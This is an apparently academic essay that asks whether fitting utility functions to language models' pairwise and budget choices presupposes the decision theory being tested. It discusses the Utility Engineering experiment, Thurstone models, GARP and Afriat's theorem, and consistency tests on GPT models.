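# Whether inferring preferences from choices presupposes the decision theory being tested

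## How preferences are read from an AI system's choices

Revealed-preference inference means working out what someone prefers from what they choose. Economists apply it to shoppers, psychologists to laboratory volunteers and, more recently, AI researchers to large language models. The AI researchers ask a model to choose between two options, repeat the question for thousands of pairs, and then look for a set of numbers, one for each option, that reproduces the answers. If the fit is good, they conclude that the model has coherent preferences.

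This last step may be circular, because the procedure that turns answers into numbers may already rely on the theory of rational choice that the researchers mean to test. If it does, the procedure itself would make the numbers look coherent, and the good fit would be no evidence about the model.

### Rankings, utilities and lotteries

A preference relation ranks options two at a time. For any pair it covers, the chooser either prefers one option to the other or ranks the two equal. The relation is complete when it covers every pair. Ranking two options equal is different from having no ranking of them. Someone who ranks two job offers equal will take whichever one adds a hundred dollars to the salary, while someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to after the extra hundred dollars.

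Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Researchers often call a set of choices "coherent" when it meets conditions such as completeness and transitivity, but they use different sets of conditions, so the word means little unless they list them.

Completeness and transitivity matter because they allow a chooser's preferences to be represented by a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If a chooser ranks a finite list of options completely and transitively, we can construct this function by numbering the options from worst to best and giving tied options the same number. No such function exists for a chooser who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The result for finite lists is the simplest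 case of a representation theorem, a proof that choices meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising some function.

Utilities inferred from choices among options with certain outcomes show only how the chooser ranks those options. Suppose a chooser takes a horse over a kayak, a kayak over $10, and a horse over $10. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices. So do 100, 2 and 1, which make the kayak barely better than the $10, and 100, 99 and 1, which make it nearly as good as the horse. Repeating the choices would give an observer no reason to pick one set of numbers over another. Economists call utilities ordinal if only their order is meaningful, and cardinal if the differences between them are meaningful too.

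The usual way to get cardinal utilities from a preference order is to use lotteries, options that yield different outcomes with given probabilities. Suppose the same chooser can have either a kayak for certain or a lottery that pays a horse with probability p and $10 otherwise. The chooser takes the lottery when p is close to 1, takes the kayak when p is close to 0, and ranks the two equal at some value in between, say 0.7. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes as the orthodox normative theory, values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the horse has a utility of 1 and the $10 a utility of 0, the lottery is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and so is the kayak. The 1 and the 0 are arbitrary, but whichever two numbers are used, the kayak's utility is seven tenths of the way from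 that of the $10 to that of the horse.

Suppose a chooser is indifferent between a kayak and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, this indifference gives the kayak a utility of 0.7 only if the chooser obeys expected utility theory. Someone who treats a 70% chance as if it were an even one would be indifferent between the kayak and the same lottery if the kayak's utility were only 0.5.

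### The Utility Engineering experiment

Much of the recent work on AI systems copies or responds to an experiment in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025) by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, who were based mainly at the Center for AI Safety. They wanted to know whether language models have coherent values or merely repeat opinions from their training text.

The researchers used a list of 500 outcomes, each described in a short text. The outcomes range from the trivial ("You receive a kayak") to the catastrophic, such as an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and include some about jobs, money, public policy and the legal standing of AI systems. The researchers showed pairs of these outcomes, labelled Option A and Option B, to 18 open-source models and 5 proprietary ones. For each pair, they asked the model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and instructed it to reply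 with a single letter. Experimenters call this a forced choice because the instructions don't allow answers such as "equal" or "I cannot compare them".

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and a setting called temperature controls how random its answers are. The group used a temperature of 1.0, at which answers can vary, so in most experiments it asked each question ten times. It also asked each question with the two outcomes swapped, because some models tend to reply "A" (or "B") whatever the letter stands for. The group then pooled the answers from both orders to calculate how often the model chose one outcome over the other. If a model always replies "A" for a pair, it chooses each outcome 50% of the time, and the analysis treats it as indifferent between them.

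Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about every pair ten times in each order would take nearly 2.5 million questions. Mazeika and colleagues instead began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and computed provisional utilities from the answers. They then asked mainly about pairs whose provisional utilities were close together and whose outcomes had come up least, recomputed the utilities, and repeated the process. They also describe an optional last step, which adds the fitted model's confident predictions for pairs that were never asked about and then fits the utilities once more. The provisional utilities therefore help determine which pairs are asked about, and in the optional step they are also used to generate some of the data.

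To turn frequencies into utilities the group used a Thurstone model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It is one of the random utility models, in which each choice maximises a utility that varies randomly from one occasion to the next. In a Thurstone model the variation follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how widely its utility scatters around the average. On every occasion chance supplies one utility for x and, independently, one for y, and the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

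P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of the point z. The square root is there because the difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal, with a variance equal to the sum of the two.

Suppose both variances are 1, so that the square root is √2, or about 1.41, and a model chooses the horse over the kayak 76% of the time. Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, and 0.71 × 1.41 is about 1, so the horse's average utility exceeds the kayak's by about 1. A frequency of 50% gives a gap of 0, and 92% gives a gap of about 2. No finite gap matches a frequency of 100%, so the fit can only make the gap large. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which borrows the set-up, fixes every variance at 1, as in this example. Mazeika and colleagues instead estimate the variances together with the averages.

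Some gap between two averages will match the choice frequency for any single pair, but one set of averages may not match several overlapping pairs. Suppose the variances stay at 1, and the model chooses the horse over the kayak 76% of the time and the kayak over the $10 also 76% of the time. Each frequency implies a gap of about 1, so the gap between the horse and the $10 should be about 2, and the model should choose the horse over the $10 about 92% of the time. If it does so only half the time, no three averages will match all three frequencies, and the fitting program finds the averages that come closest. The group uses the overall quality of this fit to measure how coherent the underlying preferences are.

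### What the experiment found, and what has held up since

The group reports its results as trends across models of increasing capability. It measured capability largely by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects.

More capable models were more decisive. Their choice frequencies were further from 50%, and they stuck to the same outcome when the order changed. The group interprets this as a form of emerging completeness, but grants that decisive answers could still be arranged at random. The interpretation is loose because, by definition, a chooser who ranks every pair equal is just as complete as one with strong views on every pair. Also, a chooser who cannot compare two outcomes has no way to show it when the question accepts only "A" or "B".

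The group drew random triples of outcomes and checked for cycles, in which the model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in one triple out of four, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Part of the gap may come from the list of outcomes, though. Some pairs are easy to rank, such as a kayak and global devastation, and a triple in which one outcome loses to both of the others cannot form a cycle.

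The accuracy of the fit also rose steadily with scale. To measure it, the group treated the outcome the model chose more often in each pair as the preferred one, whether the model chose it 55% or 95% of the time, and checked how often the fitted utilities ranked that outcome higher.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models "do indeed form coherent value systems that grow stronger with model scale", and say the results suggest "genuine internal utilities". They then treat the fitted utilities as measurements. They fit a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives saved and infer that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The fitted utilities can support that claim only if they describe something in the model, rather than just summarizing its many choices between A and B.

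Newer systems have since superseded all the models in the study, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The coherence finding still holds, at least where researchers have repeated the same kind of test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the same elicitation and type of fit on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They asked about religions, animal species, countries and policies, which gave 28 separate fits. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and 88.9% in the worst case, and the transitivity checks passed. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found fewer preference cycles in more capable models, using a design where a model has to carry out the task it picks.

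Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, extended the method to models' reports on conversations they had just had. According to the review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the larger and more capable models again gave more coherent orderings.

Newer models are coherent in the sense that their preferences rarely cycle and are easy to predict from one ranking, but they are much less coherent when the condition concerns quantities. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a test with options in graded versions, where a coherent chooser's answers should move in the same direction at every step up in grade. The answers followed this trend overall, and a curve that only rises or only falls accounted for about 93% of their variation. But the models met the strict step-by-step condition only 59.5% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. Pairwise tests of the *Utility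 Engineering* type had not revealed this inconsistency.

### Stated and revealed preference

Authors differ in how they use the words "stated" and "revealed", so a reader comparing papers can easily mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in findings. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the economists' principle that someone who chooses an object from a set reveals it to be at least as good, for them, as everything else in the set. The standard example is a shopper who takes the object home.

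Mazeika and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices, from stated preferences, which are found by asking directly which outcome someone prefers. They classify their own method mainly as measuring stated preferences, although they refer to the models' "revealed preferences" in an appendix. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, define the terms differently. For them, a model states a preference when it answers an abstract question of principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It reveals a preference when it decides a concrete case with some context, such as one in which it is told that it controls the trolley.

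Wang and colleagues object that the trolley problem is also hypothetical, and that neither answer has consequences for the model. They reserve "revealed" for choices with consequences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use the word more freely. They restrict the model to a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, and count that token as the model's revealed preference.

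The objection that the choices are hypothetical matters if the question is whether a model would act on its ranking. It matters less to the circularity worry, because the fitting program processes a table of choice frequencies the same way whether or not the choices had consequences. Revealed-preference inference in the broad sense therefore includes hypothetical choices.

### Five places where an assumption enters

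Inferring a utility function from an AI system's recorded choices requires an interpretive scheme, a set of rules for turning those choices into preferences, utilities or beliefs. The rules bring in maintained assumptions, which a test relies on but does not itself test. These assumptions concern the format of the question, the identity of the options, the noise in the choices, the scale of the utilities, and the beliefs behind the answers.

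The format of a question determines what can count as an answer. A forced choice produces a preference, or a mixture of two preferences, from any model that follows the instructions. Mazeika and colleagues translated and rephrased their questions, introduced typing errors and changed the labels, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated throughout. But every variant was still a forced choice between two outcomes. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compared the original prompt with four other formats, including a direct request for an exchange rate and a game in which the model gives up points to avoid a cost. The outcomes were 15 matters of concern to the model itself, such as shutdown and loss of memory. Of the variance that distinguished one model's ranking from another's, 87.6% depended on the format, leaving 12.4% that would hold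 across formats. This is a small study by one author, and three of its eight models were dropped from the main analysis because they gave too few usable answers. The figure also concerns differences between models, so a model could still be quite consistent within one format while ranking the same outcomes differently in another.

The fit assumes that "You receive a kayak" is the same option whether the alternative is a horse or $10, and whether it is labeled A or B. Without some such rule, the data could never show a cycle, because an observer could count a kayak offered against a horse and a kayak offered against $10 as different options, and so describe any answers as transitive.

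When an AI system chooses one outcome over another seven times in ten, the Thurstone model attributes the other three answers to random variation around a fixed average utility for each outcome. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes in its summary of the *Utility Engineering* method that the method treats leftover inconsistencies as random variation. But the same split could come from a system with no settled preference between the two outcomes, or from one whose preference shifts with some detail of the wording.

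The scale of the inferred utilities depends on the assumed shape of the noise. *Utility Engineering* can infer differences in utility from choices among sure outcomes, rather than lotteries, only because the Thurstone model converts choice frequencies into distances. Wang and colleagues use a Bradley-Terry model, a random utility model with a logistic choice curve instead of a normal one. If an AI system chooses its favourite 76% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another, the second utility gap is about 3.3 times the first under a Thurstone model with equal variances, and about 4 times under a Bradley-Terry model. Both models put the gaps in the same order, but an observer can't determine from these two frequencies which ratio is correct.

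The model's answers depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences, because the question asks about the state of the world that each option implies and the model has to work out what that is. For example, one of the 500 outcomes is that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation. Two models that care equally about jobs and prices could give opposite answers because they expect a rate rise to have different effects, and this difference in belief would appear as a difference in their fitted utilities.

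## The circularity argument, premise by premise

The circularity objection has four premises and a conclusion. D is the theory of choice that researchers want to test, such as the theory that a chooser maximises a fixed utility function.

1. Choices bear on preferences only through an interpretive scheme.
2. The interpretive scheme assumes D.
3. Under a scheme that assumes D, any choices at all come out as conforming to D.
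4. A test that no choices could fail is no test.
5. Therefore choices cannot support D.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false one.

### What interpretation has to assume

A record of choices does not directly show preferences. When a language model replies "A" to a question about a horse and a kayak, the record contains only a letter, two short texts and the order they came in. The model may favour the horse or the letter A, or it may have misread the question. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model that always replies "A" as indifferent, but another observer could say it prefers whichever option comes first. It is therefore hard to deny that inferring preferences from choices requires an interpretive scheme. That requirement alone does not make the inference circular. A doctor needs a theory of how mercury expands to read a thermometer, but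 can still use the thermometer to discover that a patient has no fever.

The best support for the premise that the scheme assumes D comes from philosophers who use decision theory to work out what people believe and want. In her chapter on decision theory for the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, Lara Buchak calls this the interpretive use of the theory and traces it to Frank Ramsey. In 1926 Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly people believe things, and he proved that if someone's preferences among bets meet certain conditions, an observer can calculate their degrees of belief and their utilities. He assumed, without checking, that people's preferences met the conditions. David Lewis later made expected utility maximisation a principle for interpreting people, which he treated as close to true by definition.

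Someone who derives utilities by Ramsey's method cannot cite them as evidence that people maximise expected utility. The circularity objection is correct about that use of choice data.

But a representation theorem can also serve as a test when its conditions hold if and only if some utility function describes the choices. An interpreter assumes the conditions and calculates the utilities, whereas a tester checks whether the choices meet the conditions, which doesn't require calculating utilities. The economist Mark Dean's lecture slides, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, use only the economists' usual rule that a chosen option is at least as good, for the chooser, as a rejected one. This rule guarantees completeness, because the person has to take something, but it doesn't guarantee transitivity, because the person could still take the horse over the kayak, the kayak over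 $10, and the $10 over the horse. So the same scheme can guarantee one part of D and leave another part open to refutation.

### Three things "presupposes" can mean

People who object that a test presupposes D may mean that the procedure guarantees a result in D's favour, which would make the test empty. They may instead have in mind one of two problems that don't make a test empty: the procedure tests D only in combination with other assumptions, or results unfavourable to D can occur but researchers blame them on something else.

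*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* contains a clear case of a guarantee. A language model gives every token it might produce next a score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. If A and B are the only permitted answers and their scores are z(A) and z(B), then

P(A) = e^z(A) / (e^z(A) + e^z(B))

This is also the formula of the conditional logit, a random utility model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in the 1970s, with scores in place of utilities. Any language model that answers with a single token is therefore guaranteed to fit a random utility model on any one menu, and so is an untrained network. The formula doesn't guarantee that an option keeps the same score when someone changes the menu or rewords an irrelevant detail. The paper therefore adds six diagnostics that models can fail, including one for transitivity, and finds that coherence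 about economic content and stability under irrelevant changes are separate achievements.

An observer can also guarantee that a person's choices fit the theory by redescribing the options until no two choices conflict. As Buchak points out, a theory that nobody can violate is no use as a norm, and it is little use for interpretation because it allows many incompatible accounts of what the person wants.

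A joint test is different, because it can fail. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, so a wrong prediction shows only that at least one of these is false. In the 1840s Uranus was off the course that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory and the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were no other planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and this time Newton's theory was wrong.

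The Duhem problem affects every science, so it can't show that inferring preferences is circular in any special way. It does require researchers to list their maintained assumptions and, where they can, check them separately, as the astronomers did by pointing telescopes at the sky.

The complaint about blame concerns what researchers do after a failure. Buchak describes someone who normally takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%, but who once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. An interpreter finds the nearest set of preferences that meets the theory's conditions, and blames the odd choice on carelessness, confusion or weakness of will. The Thurstone fit similarly attributes leftover inconsistencies to noise. Whether this protects D from refutation depends on how much the interpreter will excuse. Buchak accepts that some people's choices will have no nearby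 set of coherent preferences, and that the interpreter must then count them as unintelligible. The scheme can therefore fail, provided someone decides beforehand how near a set of preferences must be to count as nearby.

### A shopper whom no utility function fits

The premise that any choices will count as conforming to D is false for the tests that economists developed for shopping data. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to base the theory of demand on what shoppers buy rather than on unobservable utilities. His central condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), is that if a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded a different one, she never buys the second when she could have afforded the first.

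Suppose a shopper has an income of 10 and buys two goods. When their prices are 1 and 2, she buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, written (2,4). When the prices are 2 and 1, she buys (4,2). Each purchase costs 10. But at the first prices (4,2) would have cost 4 + 4 = 8, and at the second prices (2,4) would also have cost 8. She could have afforded each bundle when she bought the other, with 2 left over.

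No utility function that increases with the amount of each good can describe her choices. At the first prices she chose (2,4) when she could have bought (5, 2.5), which costs 10 and contains more of both goods than (4,2). So (2,4) must have at least as much utility as (5, 2.5), and therefore more than (4,2). At the second prices she chose (4,2) when she could have bought (2.5, 5), which contains more of both goods than (2,4). So (4,2) must have more utility than (2,4), which contradicts the first conclusion.

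WARP compares purchases two at a time. With three or more goods, a shopper's purchases can form a longer cycle even though no two of them conflict, so in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases in what is now called the strong axiom. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to test whether any utility function fits a finite list of purchases, and in 1982 Hal Varian gave the test the form economists now use, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). GARP also covers chains but allows ties. If a chain of purchases reveals bundle A to be at least as good as bundle B, the shopper must never have bought B when A would have cost less than she spent.

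Afriat's theorem states that a list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that rises with each good describes it. Finding the function comes down to finding two numbers for each purchase t: the utility u(t) of the bundle, and a positive number λ(t) for the value of an extra unit of money at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t the numbers must satisfy

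u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − amount spent at t)

For the shopper above, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 both times, so the two inequalities are u(2) − u(1) ≤ −2λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible if both λs are positive. So an observer can interpret the purchases as the theory recommends and still find that the theory is false of the shopper.

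*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using such theorems to evaluate AI systems because the tests are exact. If a model passes, its choices meet every requirement of utility maximisation, so no further analysis of the same data could find a violation. Passing does not establish what the model's preferences are, since many utility functions will usually fit the choices, and all of them may be terrible.

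GARP is still a joint test, and its most important maintained assumption is that more is better. Dean shows that without this assumption, if the shopper may pick any one of several equally good bundles, giving every bundle the same utility fits all possible data. Requiring utility to be continuous and concave (so that extra units add less and less) does not make the test stricter, however. Andrews notes that if the data fit any utility function for which there is always a slightly better bundle nearby, they also fit a continuous, concave one that rises with each good. The test also assumes that the shopper's tastes stay the same between purchases, that she reads the prices correctly, and that there is only one shopper. The last assumption may not hold for a language model, which can play many characters, so Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of choices.

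People often violate GARP slightly, so economists report a score called the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. To compute it, they shrink every budget to the same fraction of its original size before checking which bundles the chooser could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest fraction at which the choices don't contradict each other. Someone who never violates GARP scores 1. The shopper above scores 0.8, because once her budget falls below 8, she can't afford either bundle at the other's prices.

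The index can also help with the Duhem problem. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) score the same human choices against a series of increasingly strict theories, ending with expected utility. The drop from one score to the next measures how much worse the choices fit when a requirement is added, so they can identify which part of the theory fits badly instead of accepting or rejecting the whole theory.

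### When a pass means little

A result supports a theory to the extent that the result would have been less likely if the theory were false. If every possible set of choices passes a test, a pass was certain either way and supports nothing, so the premise that a real test must be possible to fail is correct. By the same reasoning, passing a test gives little support if choices would hardly ever fail it even if the theory were false. The support therefore depends on the test's power, the chance that it would detect a chooser who lacks the property being tested.

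Some pairs of budgets can't be used to test whether the shopper's choices are consistent. If prices stay the same and her income doubles, her two budget lines never cross. She can't afford anything on the higher line with the lower income, so her purchases can't contradict each other.

In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring power by simulating choosers who pick a point at random along each budget line and counting how many violate GARP. In the shopper example, a third of each budget line lies inside the other budget. A violation occurs only if both random choices land in those thirds, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and a chooser with no preferences would pass eight times out of nine. The pass rate falls quickly as budgets are added, because 25 budgets contain 300 pairs that can conflict.

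Chance baselines for pairwise choices vary just as widely. Coin flips produce a cycle in only one triple out of four, so a single triple without a cycle is weak evidence of transitivity. With ten options there are 45 pairs and 2^45, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of answers. Only 3,628,800 of these patterns, one for each ordering of the options, are fully transitive, so coin flips would produce one about once in ten million attempts.

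The fit of a utility function also needs a baseline. If someone compares three options in pairs by flipping a coin, the best-fitting ranking will match all three answers 75% of the time and two of the three otherwise, an average of 92%. That average falls towards 50% as the number of options grows, but a percentage of choices fitted is still hard to interpret on its own. A program can't predict coin flips it hasn't seen better than half the time on average, so Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4% on choices left out of the fitting is more impressive than the same figure would be on the choices used for it.

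*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, in which AI systems build models of how people choose under risk. The study scores the models on fit and on restrictiveness, which measures how much a model rules out. Changing the instructions altered restrictiveness, but the fit score stayed between 0.985 and 0.994, so someone looking only at fit would have missed the difference.

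### Budget tests of language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues ran the first budget test on a GPT model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), using GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. Depending on the version of the test, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave similar tasks to 347 Americans.

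In the four versions, 95, 89, 81 and 92 of the 100 runs contained no violation of GARP. The test had high power against random choice, since 99.9% of Bronars's random choosers violated GARP on the same design. Two changes of format produced much worse results. One reversed how the prompt stated prices, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", without changing which bundles the model could choose. The other had the model pick from a menu of 11 options instead of dividing the points freely.

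| Average CCEI | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, standard format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Human participants | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reversed | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, 11-option menu | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

These drops are a clear instance of the Duhem problem. GPT-3.5 may have had no stable preferences, which the standard format hid by chance, or it may have had them and misread the reversed prices. Chen and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar wording led the model to give stock answers such as an even split. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always split its points evenly would have passed.

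The even split is a more worrying alternative explanation than random choice. A chooser who always spends 50 points on each good satisfies GARP on any set of budgets, because someone whose utility is the product of the two quantities would do the same. The group worried that the model's answers might cluster in one place, so it checked whether the model bought relatively less of a good as the good's relative price rose. It did, with average correlations between −0.95 and −0.99, but an even split would give exactly −1. The utility functions that the group fitted afterwards are better evidence, because they include a parameter that is 0 for an even split and higher for a chooser who shifts spending towards the cheaper good. For GPT-3.5 it was between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four versions, so the model was not just splitting its points evenly.

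Chen and colleagues tested the choices for consistency before estimating any utilities, which answers part of the circularity objection. They estimated utilities only from runs and people with a CCEI of at least 0.95. In the two altered formats, the model's scores were so low that they declined to estimate utilities for it.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social versions on four later models, all since replaced by newer ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 in both versions, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.953 and 0.994. Presenting the choices as a menu of 21 options, a kind of change that had worsened GPT-3.5's results, made no significant difference to the two large models. In the risk version, however, Llama's score fell from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen's from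 0.980 to 0.902. Putting all 25 decisions into one prompt, instead of asking them in turn, lowered the small models' scores more. Qwen's risk score fell to 0.739 and Llama's social score to 0.756, while the large models stayed above 0.99.

So the large models don't necessarily fail when the format changes. But both ways of asking kept the 25 decisions within one conversation, so the scores don't show that a model would choose consistently across separate conversations.

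Researchers disagree about the effect of giving a model a persona. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried 14 personas, varying in age, sex and occupation among other things, and found no significant effect on any model's CCEI. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Andrews also notes that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and fairly few budgets. With two goods, any inconsistency appears as a direct conflict between two choices, so the design doesn't test for the longer cycles that led Houthakker to extend WARP. Tests with more goods would be harder to pass, and they cost little to run on a language model.

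Moral questions have produced far more failures than shopping. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, each answered with a number from 0 to 5. In each of 161 rounds, the model chose one of 100 sets of five answers, drawn at random from those that a budget-like constraint allowed. The method doesn't assume that more is better, since a model's ideal answer may be in the middle of the scale.

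None of the models satisfied GARP. Seror had expected some violations even from a consistent model, because its favourite answers might be missing from the 100 on offer. He therefore compared each model with simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers, compared with about two expected by luck. The seven included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but also a Llama model with only a billion parameters. Their estimated ideal answers were all between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5, so a habit of choosing the most neutral-looking answer could account for much of the consistency.

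## Forced answers and what counts as the same option

Budget tests and pairwise questions both make the model choose in every round, so any ranking a researcher builds from the answers will cover every pair in the questions, whether or not the model had a ranking of its own. Before fitting anything, researchers have to decide whether to force a choice and when options on two different occasions count as the same option. Either decision can determine part of the result.

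### What an A-or-B answer leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that, for some pairs of outcomes, a chooser might neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Forced choices can't reveal this, even when the model has more time to think. One version of the prompt in *Incoherent Values?* lets the model reason at length but still tells it to finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". Because the format guarantees completeness, it can't test whether the model's preferences are complete.

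The group's substitute test measures decisiveness. A model can fail it, but a model can also pass without having complete preferences. Suppose a model couldn't compare most of the outcomes, and whenever it couldn't, it chose the one with the shorter description. It would be perfectly decisive, and swapping the order of the options wouldn't change its answers.

Allowing a neutral answer can change the findings. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines whether language models favour particular cultures. It reports that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could choose indifference. One of its examples is a forced choice between saving 10 lives in the United States and saving 10 in Nigeria. A model with even a slight lean has to reveal it when forced to choose, and over many questions a fitting program can turn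 the lean into an exchange rate between lives. A neutral answer doesn't prove that the model has no lean, though. Developers train models to be tactful, and a tactful model might call the lives equal whatever it would have chosen if forced.

### The small-improvement test

A small bonus can help to distinguish a tie from a gap. Leonard Savage suggested in 1954 that if someone is truly indifferent between two options, adding any bonus to one of them should decide the matter. Philosophers later turned this into an argument that some preferences are incomplete. Take two job offers, A and B, and let A+ be job A with an extra $100 of salary. Suppose that someone

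1. prefers neither A nor B to the other,
2. prefers A+ to A, and
3. still does not prefer A+ to B.

Suppose a person prefers neither A nor B to the other, prefers A+ to A, and does not prefer A+ to B. If the person ranked A and B equal, transitivity would require them to prefer A+ to B. So either the person has no ranking of A and B, or their preferences are not transitive. This pattern therefore tests completeness and transitivity together.

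With a chooser whose answers vary, an experimenter has to work with frequencies. The pattern to look for is that A and B each win half the time, A+ nearly always beats A, and A+ still wins only about half the time against B. Unfortunately, a chooser with complete and transitive preferences can produce the same pattern if the noise in A and A+ is shared. Suppose that on each occasion the utilities are

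A: m + e

A+: m + 0.1 + e

B: m + f

where m is the average utility of both jobs, 0.1 is the value of the bonus, and e and f are independent random amounts with a variance of 1. Sharing e makes sense because A and A+ are the same job. If the chooser feels gloomy about the commute today, the gloom affects both.

When the choice is between A+ and A, e cancels and the chooser picks A+ every time. When the choice is between A+ and B, e doesn't cancel, and the chooser picks A+ with probability Φ(0.1/1.41), or about 53%. An experimenter would need roughly 2,500 choices between A+ and B to have an 80% chance of telling 53% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. With ten or twenty repetitions, the result would look like a tie.

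Increasing the bonus helps a little to distinguish noisy choices from an inability to compare the jobs. Under shared noise, A+ should beat B about 64% of the time when the bonus is worth 0.5, and 76% when it is worth 1. Someone who can't compare the jobs and picks at random might stay at 50% over a range of bonuses and then switch suddenly. But this person might also become gradually more willing to take the improved job, so the way choices change with the bonus is only suggestive.

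The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fit doesn't allow shared noise, because it draws the utilities of any two outcomes independently. It can still produce the pattern if B has a large variance and A and A+ have very small ones. Running the test in both directions rules this out. If B+ also nearly always beats B but ties with A, then B must have a small variance too, and A+ should beat B nearly every time. A two-sided test could therefore give evidence against the fitted model, though it wouldn't show whether the cause was a gap in the preferences or shared noise.

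*Incoherent Values?* uses prompts that compare graded versions of an outcome with a fixed alternative, which is half of the design required for the small-improvement test. The test also requires comparing neighbouring grades with each other.

### Letting people pay not to choose

Letting people pay to avoid the choice gives better evidence. On the noise account, the chooser has a favourite at every moment, or at worst an exact tie, and so gains nothing by paying. Someone with no ranking of the options might well pay. But declining to pay doesn't show that someone has a ranking, because a person who can't compare two jobs may also just pick one.

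People also put off decisions because they hope to learn more or find something better, so a good experiment has to rule this out. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir showed subjects two gambles, or two student apartments, and let them take one or pay to see another option. In the hard pairs, each option was better in one respect, such as a 65% chance of $15 against a 30% chance of $35. In the easy pairs, one option was plainly worse, such as a 65% chance of $14 against a 65% chance of $15. Subjects asked for another option 64% of the time when the pair was hard and 40% of the time when it was easy. A wish for something better can't explain the difference, because the best gamble in the easy pair, the 65% chance of $15, was also available in the hard pair. Someone who simply takes the best option therefore has no more reason to search in the hard pair.

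The same researchers asked students to imagine a one-day sale on CD players. When the shop offered a popular Sony for $99, 34% said they would wait. When it also offered a better Aiwa, also a bargain at $169, 46% said they would wait. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105, only 24% did. Noise alone wouldn't make people less likely to buy when the shop adds an attractive option.

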